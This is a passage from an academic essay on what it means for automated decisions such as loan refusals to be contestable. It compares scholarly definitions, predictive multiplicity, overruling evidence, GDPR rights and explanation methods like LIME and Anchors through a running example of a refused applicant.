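- Performance: how accurate the system is, how testers measured this, which inputs mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses are, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
- The division of labour: what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is responsible.

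Each kind of information helps patients protect an interest. They need to know about the data to guard their privacy and avoid harm from errors, and about bias to protect themselves from discrimination. The other two kinds also help them avoid harm. A hospital does not have to give every patient all thirteen items, because most patients will probably not want to contest anything. But it must always tell them if a professional used advice from an AI system.

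The list is concrete enough for a hospital to check its practice against, but it is weak on disputes over norms. If Ana's lender adopted the list, she would learn that her career break was one of the inputs that mattered most. None of the thirteen items would require the lender to justify holding parental leave against her.

### Openness throughout a system's life

Alfrink and colleagues give the broadest definition in their 2022 design framework. They call AI contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life and sets up a "procedural relationship" between decision subjects and the people who control the system. They drew the framework from a review of earlier literature, including the work of Hirsch, Almada and Sarra. It lists five features of the system and six practices, mostly for its developers. The examples below apply them to Ana's lender.

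| Element | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against harmful behaviour | Feature | A second system checks each refusal and passes disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control over decisions | Feature | A loan officer can correct or override an estimate |
| Explanations of the system's behaviour | Feature | The lender gives reasons for a refusal and can reproduce it from its records |
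| Requests for human review and intervention | Feature | Ana puts her case to someone with the power to change the decision |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Feature | The lender publishes how it built and tested the model |
| Safeguards before development | Practice | The lender assesses likely harms before it commissions a model |
| Open dispute over the design | Practice | Borrowers argue with developers about which features the model should use |
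| Quality assurance during development | Practice | Developers test the model for bias before release |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Practice | The lender monitors results and learns from successful appeals |
| Risk mitigation | Practice | The lender trains its staff in the model's limits |
| Third-party oversight | Practice | An outside body audits the system |

Alfrink's group applied the framework to cars that Amsterdam uses for parking enforcement. Cameras on the cars read number plates, and software checks whether each driver has paid. If not, a person looks at four photographs before the system issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

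That process already comes after the decision and involves a human. But the city was also exploring whether the cars could detect rubbish on the street or help to enforce a tax on outdoor advertising. Under the lifecycle definition, a resident who objects to this extra surveillance should have a way to dispute the system, even without a fine to appeal.

It is not obvious who should speak for such residents. The group showed a video of an imagined contestable camera car to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in Amsterdam and interviewed them about it. Representation emerged as one of the main difficulties in involving citizens.

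The lifecycle definition gives no way to rank systems that only partly meet it, or to tell how many of the framework's eleven elements are enough. For example, one lender might consult borrowers about its model but take a year to answer appeals, while another consults nobody but corrects errors within a week. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework and that most of the literature behind it is theoretical.

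### Information as a basis for demanding revocation

Huang and Grote think that the lifecycle definition mixes contestability with justification, by which they mean defending the use of a model at all. They prefer a narrower definition because the two may require different information. They define contestability as providing information that a decision subject can use as a basis for demanding that the decision maker revoke a decision. "Revoke" is shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure.

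They chose the word "information" because it covers more than "explanation". If the lender told Ana that the model was very uncertain about her, this would not explain the refusal, but it would help her argue against it. The information also need not concern the model's internal logic, because the error may lie elsewhere. In Ana's case, it is in her file. They then ask how well counterfactual explanations supply such information.

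"As a basis" reflects that information alone does not win a case. Ana's payslip is equally good evidence whether or not the law obliges her lender to hear appeals, but it is much more useful to her if the lender has that obligation. The phrase keeps such background conditions out of the definition. The drawback is that, under a literal reading, a decision could count as contestable even where nobody has to respond to the challenge.

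The information must still be compelling, which could mean strong enough to prompt a review (the review standard) or strong enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). How much evidence each standard requires depends on the law or practice in the field. Huang and Grote adopt the review standard, which they call the triggering standard, so the information is compelling if it shows a serious possibility of error. This fits their broad sense of "revoke", which includes asking for a review.

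Ana's payslip would probably meet the review standard. To meet the overturn standard, she might also need her employer to confirm the figure and the lender to rerun the model. The choice of standard matters more for her career break. An explanation showing that the break lowered her estimate would suggest possible discrimination, but she could hardly prove it without data on other applicants, which the lender holds. If contestability required enough evidence to overturn the decision, she could not contest this part of it without evidence that she might be able to get only through a review.

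Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated, and their definition is hardest to apply when a person is involved. If a loan officer sees the estimate of 0.66 and then refuses Ana, the officer may have misused a sound estimate or adjusted for a poor one. Ana would need to know how the officer used the estimate as well as how the model produced it. Huang and Grote acknowledge that many fields require human involvement but set the problem aside.

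Other recent work also defines contestability narrowly. Freiesleben and colleagues limit contestability to reversing decisions and leave out other aspects of a system that people might contest. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats contestation as a challenge to whether a decision was correct.

### How experts use the word

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI from European universities and public institutions. Each expert sorted 40 cards naming ways of explaining or contesting decisions into groups of their own choosing. The experts also discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm, first taking the side of a fictional claimant it had flagged and then the side of the agency. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

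The experts sorted the explanation cards in much the same way, often into a single group with a name like "transparency". They sorted the contestation cards in more varied ways, under headings such as "control", "appeals procedure", "rectification", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". Individuals pursue some of these after a decision, while an audit may not involve any individual complaint.

Part of the difference was whether contestation took place in or outside court. One participant said that legal scholars tend to focus on courts, although most legal activity takes place outside them. Contestation outside court could mean mediation, an ombudsperson or a system with a built-in way to ask for human help. The experts were less familiar with these methods. They all knew about appeals and redress, but "contestability" and the design research on it were new to some of them. One said they preferred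 the word "redress".

The experts also distinguished individual from collective contestation. A claimant can dispute a fraud flag, but a group may be better placed to show that the algorithm disproportionately targets vulnerable people. One participant predicted that agencies that handled contestation properly would be "submerged by requests", which is a practical argument against setting the review standard too low.

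The study had 14 participants, some of whom the researchers found through their own networks, so it cannot show how common each usage is. The researchers also withheld participants' occupations to protect anonymity, so readers cannot compare lawyers with engineers. But the card sorting shows that experts who work on the same regulations can mean quite different things by contestability.

### Five questions on which the definitions differ

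The definitions differ mostly on what people contest, who contests it, when, to what standard and for what purpose. The table compares the definitions on these five points.

| Definition | What is contested | By whom | When | To what standard | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | A prediction or score | Expert users, who may also be the people assessed | During use | None given | Correcting errors and preventing misuse of scores |
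| Almada | A decision and the design behind it | Users, third parties and stakeholders | From design onwards | "Effective" intervention, not specified | Protecting the rights of data subjects |
| Most submissions in Lyons and colleagues | Decisions with a significant impact; for many, also the system's design and use | Decision subjects or people acting for them | After the decision | None agreed | Protection and redress for individuals |
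| Kluttz and colleagues | Predictions and the reasoning behind them | Mainly professionals who use the system | During use | None given | Responsible use and better predictions |
| Ploug and Holm | Use of data, bias, performance and division of labour | Patients | After the diagnosis | A plausible general claim of bias can trigger an individual check; otherwise none | Protection from harm, discrimination and loss of privacy |
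| Alfrink and colleagues | The whole system | Decision subjects, third parties and the system's controllers | Throughout its life | None given | Continuous improvement of the system |
| Huang and Grote | One fully automated decision | A layperson, possibly with expert help | After the decision | The review standard | Revocation, including review or correction |

The answers depend on one another. A definition that lets people contest a model's design has to cover more than the individual applicant, because one person's file rarely contains the evidence. Ana can prove her income with a payslip, but nothing in her records could show that a threshold of 0.70 is too high. Timing also matters, because there is no decision to overturn until the lender has made one. A borrower who objects to the career-break feature at a design meeting is trying to persuade the developers, and evidence about one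 applicant's refusal is of little relevance to that discussion.

The definitions are least complete on the standard a challenge must meet. Only Huang and Grote set a general standard, and it covers only the start of a review. Under the other definitions, Ana and her lender could agree that the refusal of her loan is contestable and still disagree about whether her payslip obliges anyone to review it.

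## Defining contestability by error in the decision

Ana and her lender could argue more usefully about her payslip if they first agreed on what the right decision would have been. Freiesleben, Meding and König therefore define a decision as contestable when it differs from the one that is correct by the decision maker's own standards. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

### Three decisions about one applicant

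The definition compares three decisions, each written as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true features are x, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, which is roughly the share of repayers in a very large group of such people. The lender knows neither Y nor p. It has an estimate p̂ of p and a file x̃, which may contain mistakes. The threshold is still τ.

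| Decision | In symbols | In words | For Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = 1 if Y = 1 | Approve the people who would repay | Approve if she would repay, which nobody knows |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ | Approve the people whose true features give a high enough true probability | Approve if more than 70% of people with her features repay |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ | Approve the people whose file gives a high enough estimate | Refuse, because the estimate is 0.66 |

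A decision is *normatively contestable* if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and *epistemically contestable* if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is the one a lender would make if it knew exactly how the features relate to repayment but could not see the future.

Even when nobody makes a mistake, a decision can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. If a lender with a perfect model refuses 100 applicants who have accurate files and a true repayment probability of 0.66, about 66 of them would have repaid. Those refusals are normatively contestable, but none of the 100 is epistemically contestable. Freiesleben and colleagues give the extreme case of an applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay.

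Ana's refusal is normatively contestable if she would have repaid. She can't prove that when she applies, and the refusal prevents her from showing it later. Epistemic contestability is a more practical target for a review because it depends on her features and on how people with those features behave. But nobody observes p(x) directly either, so she needs an indirect way to show that the lender got it wrong.

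Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several common explanation methods reveal at most an error in a case similar to the contested one, which need not affect the contested decision. They propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong feature values, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

### Equally good models that disagree

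Two models can each be right about 90% of applicants and wrong about a different 10%. When equally good models disagree about the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that it is inherent in machine learning and doesn't mean the developer was careless. As long as a model makes some errors, other models can usually make as many errors about different people. Developers also make many choices that affect individual predictions, such as how to prepare the data and which type of model to train. Some choices are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training.

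Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The usual definition relies on performance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, defines the set as every model in a given class whose error rate is at most ε above that of a reference model. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, applied to the same data and with the same minimum performance. They argue that this keeps the models consistent with both the data and the developers' background knowledge. Their definition would exclude a model that performed well but relied on assumptions the lender would have rejected.

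Their Theorem 4 concerns the chance that a model drawn at random from this process decides a person's case wrongly. Let a be the share of models that approve Ana. The proof takes two lines:

- If refusing her is correct, a random model errs when it approves her, which has probability a.
- If approving her is correct, a random model errs when it refuses her, which has probability 1 − a.

In both cases the probability of error is at least the smaller of a and 1 − a. If the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 38 approve Ana while 62 refuse her, the estimated bound is 0.38. The theorem assumes that the features on file are accurate, but the inequality holds even if they are not, as long as one of the two answers is right.

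The bound shows that the lender's way of producing models is unreliable for Ana, because at least 38% of the models it might have used get her case wrong, whichever answer is correct. It does not mean that her refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 38 approving models are wrong and the lender happened to use one that was right. If approval is correct, the 62 refusing models are wrong, including the lender's.

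Turning the split into a probability that Ana's refusal was wrong requires a further assumption. If each of the 100 models were equally likely to have the right answer about her, the chance that she should have been approved would be 38%. Freiesleben and colleagues come close to this assumption when they argue that all the models have an equal claim to represent the truth, unless the lender has a good reason to think its chosen model is better. But models trained on the same records can share faults. If those records misreport the repayments of people who took parental leave, all 100 models might refuse Ana wrongly, and the bound would be zero.

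The bound also can't exceed one half, so on its own it never shows that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. In Ana's case, most of the models agree with the lender. The split seems to me a strong reason to look at her application again but a weak reason to reverse the decision, so I would count it towards the review standard and not the overturn standard.

Other researchers treat disagreement between models as a reason for scrutiny. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such disagreement may give a refused person grounds to question whether a decision is fair and objective. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes sending medical cases with unstable predictions to a human. It also cites Creel and Hellman's philosophical argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently wrong. On that view, Ana would need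 to explain why she is entitled to a decision that does not depend on a random seed.

The models could split 38 to 62 on Ana's case for different reasons. Their estimates might all lie between 0.66 and 0.74, close together but on both sides of the threshold. Or they might range from 0.30 to 0.95 because the lender has few records of people like her. Gathering more information would help a reviewer much more in the second case.

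Computing the split exactly would require listing every good model, which is generally intractable according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), so developers usually sample or search for good models instead. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend retraining the model with different settings or variations of the data, which is simple and works with any type of model. A sample of 100 models gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a 38% share. The estimate also tends to be too low when the sample is small, and it is always zero with a single model because there is no other model to compare it with.

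Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the disagreement to the person concerned. They say the lender should draw the models at random and without regard to that person's features, so that it cannot pick models that agree with its decision. A lender could still reduce the apparent disagreement without making its decisions better founded. It could define its selection process narrowly, for instance by fixing most of the arbitrary choices in advance.

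### Wrong facts in the file

Ana's income is a much simpler case, because correcting it in the file would raise her estimate to 0.78 and change the decision.

Theorem 5 formalizes this argument under the assumption that the model's decisions are epistemically correct whenever it receives true features. If Ana proves that her true features are x, and d̂(x) differs from d̂(x̃), then the lender's refusal is epistemically contestable. This follows because the model's approval at her true income is correct by assumption, and the lender made the opposite decision.

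The assumption is strong, since no real lending model is right about everybody. But the proof needs it only at Ana's true features. The lender cannot easily deny it there because, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, that would mean questioning the model it relies on. Ana can therefore hold the lender to its own method without showing that the method is good.

This is hard to combine with the argument from multiplicity, which casts doubt on the model. Ana could still use both if she kept them separate. If the lender trusts its model, the corrected income gets her the loan, and if the lender doesn't, it should not have relied on the model to refuse her. The lender could also rerun all 100 models with the correct income. If 95 of them now approved her, her case would no longer depend much on which model the lender had chosen.

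By this definition, a mistake in the file is not enough by itself to make a decision contestable. If correcting her income had raised her estimate only to 0.69, the lender would still have refused her under its model. She would still have the right to have the data corrected, but she could not use the mistake to contest the refusal.

Errors of this kind are hard to spot from outside. Freiesleben and colleagues mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. They propose letting people see the data used about them and query the model with other values. Huang and Grote give the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask applicants to confirm their records than to hope that an explanation exposes the mistake.

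### Evidence the model never had

A file can be accurate and still leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues use the example of a student accused of cheating, who shows the professor early drafts and handwritten notes. In their terms, extra information E is *overruling evidence* if adding it changes the epistemically correct decision:

d(x) ≠ d(x, e), where d(x, e) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x, E = e) > τ.

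Suppose Ana really did earn 24,000 and 66% of people with her recorded features repay. Those features include a gap in employment but not the reason for it. If 80% of otherwise similar people repay when the gap was parental leave and they returned to the same employer, a letter from her employer confirming both facts is overruling evidence. The letter makes the refusal incorrect, even though the decision was correct given what the lender knew at the time.

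Huang and Grote describe a medical case with the same structure. A model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, which is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron. The model can be accurate for vegans in general and still be wrong about him.

The argument for considering such evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced in the 1940s. Under this principle, a person estimating a probability should use all the relevant evidence available. I. J. Good published the best-known argument for the principle in 1967, although Janina Hosiasson had anticipated his argument in 1931, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

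Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof with the example of a hiker deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, when the chance of rain is 20%. Carrying it is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. The expected value of carrying it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the hiker should leave it at home. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95%, and carrying the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance of rain is 15%, and the hiker should still leave the umbrella at home.

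Someone who checks the barometer can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so free information cannot lower the expected value of acting well, and sometimes it leads to a better choice. Schurz stresses that this holds for any assignment of values to outcomes, provided the evidence takes almost no money or effort to obtain.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, denies that Good's conclusion holds in general. Schurz replies that one of the counterexamples involves costly information, and that others are unusual cases in which a past event already influences what the person will choose. Only the point about cost affects lenders, who would have to pay staff to read what applicants send in.

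The hiker looks at the barometer every day, whatever it shows, but the lender sees only what applicants choose to submit, and they will mostly send documents that help them. A lender that took each favourable letter at face value and drew no conclusion from missing ones would overestimate some applicants. Ana's letter is still relevant, but the lender has to take into account that she chose to send it.

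Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that overruling evidence is difficult to use in practice. The lender does not have a model for every fact an applicant might raise, so the applicant has to explain why the new fact changes her chance of repaying. They expect the result to look like a negotiation. They argue that the lender should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant.

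### Does more evidence mean fewer wrong decisions?

Theorem 6 is meant to support the duty to consider extra evidence. Assume that the lender knows the true probabilities, both for the recorded features X and for X together with E. According to the theorem, the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions is never higher with the extra evidence than without it:

P(d* ≠ d(X, E)) ≤ P(d* ≠ d(X)).

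As stated, this is true for a threshold of one half but not for thresholds in general. The first step of the proof in the paper's appendix is that the lender makes the fewest errors by comparing the true probability with τ. The second is that a rule that ignores E is one of the rules the lender could have used, so it cannot do better than the best rule. The second step is sound. The first holds when τ is 0.5, the value in the paper's numerical counterexamples, because predicting the more likely outcome minimizes errors. With a threshold of 0.9, the lender refuses people who will probably repay, and most of those refusals are errors.

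The inequality fails in the following example. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.9 has 1,000 applicants who look identical on file. Half belong to a group in which everyone repays, and half to a group in which 89% repay. Without further evidence, each applicant has a repayment probability of 0.945, so the lender approves them all and makes 55 errors, one for each person in the second group who defaults. If the lender then learns who belongs to which group, it approves the first group and refuses the second, because 0.89 is below 0.9. The second group includes 445 people who would have repaid, so the error rate rises from 5.5% to 44.5%.

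The theorem can be repaired by weighting errors. Counting errors treats a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally serious, but a high threshold implies that the lender does not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be rational to block a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the resulting threshold when correct decisions cost nothing:

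τ = cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal).

A threshold of 0.9 means that a wrong approval costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal. (Ana's lender, with a threshold of 0.70, implicitly treats a wrong approval as about 2.3 times as costly.) The example then comes out as the theorem intended:

| Policy for 1,000 applicants | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | Errors counted equally | Errors weighted 9 to 1 |
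|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 55 | 0 | 55 | 495 |
| Separate the groups | 0 | 445 | 445 | 445 |

The repair works in general. Let a wrong approval cost τ and a wrong refusal cost 1 − τ, which gives the right ratio. Approving someone with repayment probability p has an expected cost of τ(1 − p), and refusing them has an expected cost of (1 − τ)p. Approval has the lower expected cost exactly when p > τ, so using τ as the approval threshold minimises the weighted cost, and the rest of the proof still holds. The result is a case of Good's argument, with the lender's costs in place of the hiker's values.

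The corrected theorem is less helpful to applicants than the original, which guaranteed fewer wrong decisions. The corrected one guarantees only a lower total error when errors are weighted as the lender chooses. In the example, the lender's only errors when it ignores the extra evidence are 55 approvals that no applicant would want to contest, but using the evidence leaves 445 people with a normatively contestable refusal.

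Ana's case for submitting her employer's letter still holds. If the letter shows that her probability is above the threshold, the lender should approve her by its own standard. But collecting more data about everybody does not guarantee that a lender will make fewer wrongful refusals.

### Two objections

These definitions equate "contestable" with "wrong", which ordinary legal language does not. A losing party can usually appeal a judgment whether or not the judge made a mistake, and the appeal is how people find out if there was one. Article 22(3) of the GDPR likewise gives Ana a right to contest her refusal without first showing that it was incorrect. If the lender's refusal were sound and she would in fact have defaulted, the decision would be neither normatively nor epistemically contestable, but she could still demand a review under the GDPR.

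Conversely, a lender that published no address and never answered complaints could still make epistemically contestable decisions, as long as some of them were wrong. Most verbal definitions would call this lender's decisions uncontestable.

Freiesleben and colleagues answer by asking first which decisions ought to be overturned, and only then what the law entitles people to. On this reading, their definition describes what a successful contestation has to establish, and the three kinds of evidence are ways of establishing it. This fills a gap that most of the verbal definitions leave open. But it defines only when a decision should be overturned, so a separate account is still needed of who may bring a challenge and when the lender must respond.

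The second objection is that the definitions take the lender's norms as given, including the threshold, the choice of features and the goal of predicting repayment. If career breaks do predict repayment, a model that counts Ana's parental leave against her may be epistemically correct, and her complaint about it falls outside the definitions. She also could not contest the 0.70 threshold, because it is part of what makes a decision correct.

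The principle of total evidence can even favour the lender here, because it seems to require using any statistically relevant feature, including an applicant's sex. Schurz considers a factory that needs physically strong workers and might prefer men because they are stronger on average, which would be unfair to a strong woman. Schurz proposes testing each candidate's strength directly, after which sex adds no further information. By the same reasoning, a lender that knew Ana's current income, contract and debts might learn nothing more from her career break. But Schurz concedes that where this direct information is missing, accuracy and fairness to individuals can conflict.

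Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can have ethical reasons for contesting a decision, such as biased historical data, the use of protected attributes, or the use of features that stand in for them. They leave these reasons out because research on fairness already covers them, but they say that in practice people can contest on both kinds of grounds.

This is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but the definition then covers only part of what people contest. The restriction does have an advantage, because Ana can appeal to standards her lender already accepts without first having to win a moral argument. They can agree that 42,000 is not 24,000 even if they never agree on whether parental leave should count.

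Freiesleben and colleagues also recognise that their account works best when both sides want the same thing. For example, a loan applicant who will repay wants to convince the lender of that, and the lender wants customers who repay. When the two sides' interests conflict, who should supply the evidence and who should mediate remain open questions.

### Rights to this evidence under the GDPR

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have legal rights to the evidence they describe. Those people would need information about predictive multiplicity in their case, the feature values used, limited access to query the model, and a way to submit facts the model did not consider.

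The argument is strongest for the feature values and the additional facts. Freiesleben and colleagues reason that showing people their data is the most direct way to correct inaccuracies, which is an aim of Recital 71. The separate rights of access and correction also support this. For additional facts, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the Article 22(3) right to express a point of view, which would mean little if the lender could refuse to look at Ana's letter.

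The argument for query access and multiplicity relies on what the recital says about statistical procedures and on a broad reading of the right to an explanation, under which the right covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about. This argument is more open to dispute, because a recital is not binding by itself and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. A lender could respond that it never applied the other 99 models to Ana.

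Frohnapfel and colleagues, including Meding, find a different legal basis for reporting multiplicity. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and that strong disagreement between models shows that a prediction about someone is unreliable. But under their proposal, the information would go to the organisation using the system. Ana's lender would learn that its models disagreed about her, but Ana would need some other right to learn it herself.

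Lenders might object that it is expensive to train several models to the same standard, expose some of their proprietary methods, and read whatever applicants send them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the demands could be significant, but argue that without this evidence the right to contest could become meaningless. They suggest that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest them.

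## Whether explanation methods give people grounds to contest

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to provide evidence that goes well beyond a standard explanation. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would be enough, and they often cite the right to contest as a reason for developing them.

### The case for explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, make the best-known case that explanations can give people grounds to contest decisions. They propose that organisations give a counterfactual explanation with every automated decision, favourable or not, even where the law does not require one. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The lender can give this explanation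 without revealing how its model works, and the applicant can understand it without technical knowledge.

The argument that counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions starts from a gap in the GDPR. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but organisations need not specify which data most influenced a decision, so someone looking for a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of entries. A counterfactual narrows the search. If it mentions income, for example, an applicant can check the income on file and contest the decision if the figure is wrong.

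How much this helps depends on what happens after the challenge, which the GDPR leaves open. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- A human makes a new decision and ignores the algorithm.
- A human makes a new decision, taking into account the algorithm's output, the person's objections or both.
- A human checks the data and the process, and the algorithm decides again.
- The algorithm decides again without any human involvement.

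If a human decides the case afresh, an explanation of the old decision has no practical effect on the new one. In the other three cases, an explanation can help the person contesting the decision point to wrong data or a doubtful inference.

People can also compare an explanation with their own sense of what should matter. If Ana learned that she would have got the loan by asking for more money, she would suspect a fault, because larger loans are normally harder to repay. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that people usually rely on intuition to judge from a description of a model whether its decisions are defensible. They find this unsatisfactory. People value machine learning partly because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition, so a surprising explanation may reflect a real pattern. They argue that people also need an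 explanation of how the developers built the model.

### Three methods applied to Ana

Counterfactual explanation methods search for a point close to the person's file at which the model decides differently. Suppose the lowest income that would have got Ana the loan is 31,000. If the lender told her so, she would realise that her file is wrong, because she earns 42,000. Which points are close depends on how the lender measures distance, including how large a change in income it treats as equivalent to one month of career break.

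LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model around one person with a weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. LIME generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from Ana, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a linear regression g(x) = Σ wₖxₖ to the results. The weight wₖ shows how much a higher value of feature k raises or lowers the estimate near Ana. Income would probably get a positive weight and the length of her career break a negative one. The error of the fit, LF(g, p̂), is the average squared difference between g and the model.

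The same three researchers introduced Anchors in 2018. It produces a rule, and similar applicants who meet the rule almost always get the same decision. Ana's anchor might be "income below 31,000 and a career break". If the model refuses 98% of the invented applicants who meet both conditions, the anchor has a precision of 0.98. Ana would learn that small changes to her other features would rarely have helped while these two stayed the same.

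### Errors near Ana's case and errors in it

Freiesleben and colleagues examine what a clash between an explanation and an intuition can prove. They assume that the intuition is correct, which favours the person contesting. Even so, they conclude that the clash reveals only an error somewhere near the person's case. They define two kinds of nearby error, using a small distance ε around the file:

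- A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model makes a wrong decision at some point x within that distance, so that d̂(x) ≠ d(x).
- A model is *somewhere inaccurate* if it gives a wrong estimate at some point x within that distance, so that p̂(x) ≠ p(x).

If Ana's file is accurate and her refusal is epistemically contestable, it is also somewhere contestable, because her own case lies within the distance. If her refusal is somewhere contestable, the model is also somewhere inaccurate, because a wrong decision nearby requires a wrong estimate nearby. Neither implication holds in reverse. That a model is somewhere inaccurate is a particularly weak finding. One estimate of 0.66 where the true probability is 0.661 is enough, so almost every real model is somewhere inaccurate.

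The paper's counterexamples all use one invented model. Applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment is p(x) = x. The threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The model's estimate rises too steeply, as p̂(x) = 2x, until x = 0.5, and then falls as p̂(x) = 2 − 2x.

| Value of x | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | Refuse | Approve (wrong) |
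| Above 0.5, below 0.75 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.75 to 1 | Approve | Refuse (wrong) |

Theorem 1 concerns the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If this intuition is correct for a person and her counterfactual, and they are less than ε apart, the model's decision is contestable for at least one of them. This is because the correct decision is the same for both but the model's decisions differ, so exactly one of the model's decisions is wrong.

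The wrong decision may be the one about the counterfactual case rather than the applicant's own. The invented model refuses an applicant at 0.2 and approves one at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52, but it should refuse both. The applicant at 0.2 has found a real error, but correcting it would mean refusing the applicant at 0.26.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset, a collection of 1,000 loan records. The tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. They had let the tree grow without limits, and it was correct for only 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The inconsistency correctly suggests that the model is poor, but it does not show whether the lender should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one.

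The intuition about similar people cannot hold everywhere either. Any rule with a threshold, including the correct one, separates some people who are nearly identical. In the invented example, the correct rule refuses an applicant at 0.49 and approves one at 0.51. A lender may also have a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

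Theorem 2 concerns the intuition that a feature should affect the estimate in one direction, for example that a higher income should never reduce it. Suppose this is correct for feature k, but LIME gives the feature a negative weight. The theorem assumes that LIME varies the features independently and stays within ε of the file. The model is then somewhere inaccurate if LIME fits it well enough, meaning that

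LF(g, p̂) < Var(wₖπₖ),

where πₖ is the value of feature k among the invented applicants. The proof supposes that all the model's nearby estimates are correct. The estimates then never fall as feature k rises, while LIME's line falls. Averaged over the other features, the best such estimates could do is stay flat at the line's mean. Their mean squared distance from the line would then be Var(wₖπₖ), so LIME's error could not be smaller than this. If it is smaller, at least one nearby estimate must be wrong.

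A model can make a wrong estimate and still reach the right decision. Around x = 0.6, LIME fits the invented model perfectly with g(x) = 2 − 2x, whose slope has the wrong sign. At x = 0.55, the model estimates 0.9 when it should estimate 0.55, but it correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

An approved applicant has no reason to contest, but a refusal can also be right when the model's slope is wrong. Suppose another model's estimates fall from 0.3 to 0.1 as x rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The slope is wrong throughout this range, yet all the refusals are right.

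Theorem 3 concerns the intuition that certain facts are a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose that never having missed a payment is sufficient for approval, and that an anchor for refusal has precision 1 − δ. Then the decision is somewhere contestable if the share of invented applicants who meet both the reason and the anchor is greater than δ. For example, suppose the precision is 0.98, so δ is 0.02, and 10% of the invented applicants meet both. The lender should approve all of that 10%, but the model approves at most 2% of the invented applicants under the anchor, so it wrongly refuses at least 8%.

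In the counterexample, the model correctly approves an applicant at 0.55. The anchor for this decision is that the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75, but the correct reason is that anyone below 0.5 should be refused. This conflict shows that the model wrongly approves people just below 0.5, but not that it was wrong to approve the applicant at 0.55.

This works only because the reason does not cover the applicant. If Ana had never missed a payment, and that were sufficient for approval, her own refusal would be wrong, and she would not need an anchor to prove it. A correct reason can therefore establish more than Theorem 3 claims. The hard part is showing that the reason is correct for everyone it covers. Large debts can outweigh a very high salary, for example, though many people think such a salary is enough for a loan. Ana would probably need other borrowers' repayment records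 to prove that her reason has no such exceptions.

### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

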